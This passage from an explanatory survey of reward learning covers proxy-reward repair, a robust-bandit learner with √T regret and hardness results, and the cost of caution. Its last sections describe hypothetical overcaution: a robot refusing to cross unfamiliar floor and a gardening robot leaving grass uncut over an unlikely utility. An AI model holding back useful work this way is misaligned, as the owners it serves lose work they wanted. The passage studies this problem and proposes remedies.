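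The four test problems involved lockdown rules in a pandemic, insulin doses, motorway traffic and watering tomatoes in a small grid. On all four, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward function from scratch, and it always outperformed the reference policy. It still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random. In the insulin problem, though, training a policy for longer on the repaired reward function eventually made the policy worse, so the reward function must still have had some flaws.

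The set here contains every reward function of s, a and s′, because each is the proxy plus some correction. The true reward function can still be outside it if a person cares about something that the recorded states leave out, such as how long the same driver has been waiting at the slip road. No correction can express this, and the method would attribute the effect of the waiting time to whichever recorded feature was correlated with it. The √T guarantee also fails if the reward isn't linear in the chosen features. A better proxy solves neither problem, because it changes where the search starts and not which reward functions it can reach.

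### Hypotheses that leave things open

A learner could also make its hypotheses less specific, so that they are more likely to be true. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study this for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees what happens. They want to cover environments containing other agents as complex as the learner, since the learner can hardly model those exactly.

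An ordinary hypothesis gives each arm a probability distribution over outcomes. A robust one gives it a set of distributions, and in each round an adversary may pick any distribution from the set. The value of an arm is its expected reward when the adversary does his worst. If V\* is the value of the best arm under the true hypothesis, the learner's regret over T rounds is

T · V\* − (expected total reward).

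Suppose that, according to the true hypothesis, a commuter's train takes 35 minutes and her bus takes anything from 30 to 40. Someone who knew only this could guarantee 35 minutes by taking the train. A learner has no regret if its journeys average 35 minutes, even if the bus took 31 minutes every day. An agnostic guarantee would compare the learner's average with the bus's 31 minutes. Kosoy and Pathak choose the easier comparison because agnostic guarantees are often impossible or impractical beyond simple prediction problems.

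Their learner handles a linear version of the problem. Arms are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. For example, the equations might fix the sum of two quantities and let the adversary choose how to split it.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that summarises the combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen. It gives each arm the score

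min over outcomes y of [reward(x, y) + λ · p(x, y)],

where p(x, y) measures how far the combination of arm x and outcome y lies from what the ellipsoid covers. The penalty makes the learner optimistic, because a bad outcome lowers an arm's score much less if nothing like it has happened before. The learner plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome strays too far from the ellipsoid. It then enlarges the ellipsoid to include the new average and picks again.

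Each enlargement at least doubles a certain determinant that can't grow very large, so there are only about log T of them. Between enlargements, the learner loses at most about λ, plus about 1/λ for every round. The total is therefore roughly

λ · log T + T/λ,

and setting λ = √T makes it about √T, up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds that is about 1,000, or 0.001 per round, if one ignores the constants. No learner can do better than √T in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already require it.

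The learner also runs in polynomial time. To choose an arm, it has to maximise a minimum, which is often hard. Here, convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, leaving a quadratic problem with few constraints, which can be solved efficiently.

Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes lie in a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, the arms form a general polytope, or the equations are slightly more complicated. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which that step is easy but learning is still hard.

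Robust bandits do not solve the problem of an unknown utility. The learner may be wrong about the environment, but it knows the reward function from the start, so it knows what an outcome is worth once it sees it. The gardening robot, however, can see that the grass is short and still not know whether that is good.

The learner's class must still include the true hypothesis. Weaker hypotheses make this easier, but they also weaken the guarantee. If the commuter's hypothesis were only that the train takes up to two hours, a learner that averaged 40 minutes by bus would have no regret, even if the train always took 35 minutes.

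### The price of caution

The main objection to hedging is that a wide set of candidates makes the learner too cautious to be useful. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the example of a robot that refuses to cross an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava. Minimax regret is less cautious than maximin because it counts missed opportunities as losses, but it can have the same problem. Suppose the gardening robot adds a far-fetched third candidate, in which its owner cares only about hedgehogs that nest in long grass. Under this candidate, leaving the grass is worth 1 and mowing any of it is worth 0. Mowing even a path could now lead to a regret of 1, so the robot leaves the grass, however unlikely the candidate is.

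One reply is to take account of how likely the candidate utilities are. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* lets the designer choose how to balance expected performance against risk for each application. A simple rule of this kind gives weight w to an action's average reward and 1 − w to its lowest. If the owner wants a lawn with probability 90% and a meadow otherwise, the robot leaves the grass uncut when w is below about 0.19, mows everything when w is above about 0.56, and mows a path in between. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) extend the approach to continuous states and actions in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, and report that it beat leading imitation methods when the demonstrations were ambiguous.

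The learner can also ask more questions. It can calculate its largest possible regret without knowing the true reward function, so it can tell when caution is giving up too much reward and more feedback would be worthwhile. Lazzati and Metelli consider asking for more feedback the best way to shrink the set, but it isn't always available, since the person may be away for the summer and not answer.

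Kosoy and Pathak's learner avoids overcaution in another way, by giving little weight to kinds of trouble it hasn't encountered. This is acceptable because a bad round does limited harm and has no effect on later rounds, but a robot that might be about to drive into lava needs a different policy.

If a learner can't rule out that a person is pursuing the opposite of what she wants, none of these replies helps. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that her behaviour then fits a reward function R and its reversal −R equally well, so observing more of it won't shrink the set of candidate utilities or show which of the two is more probable.
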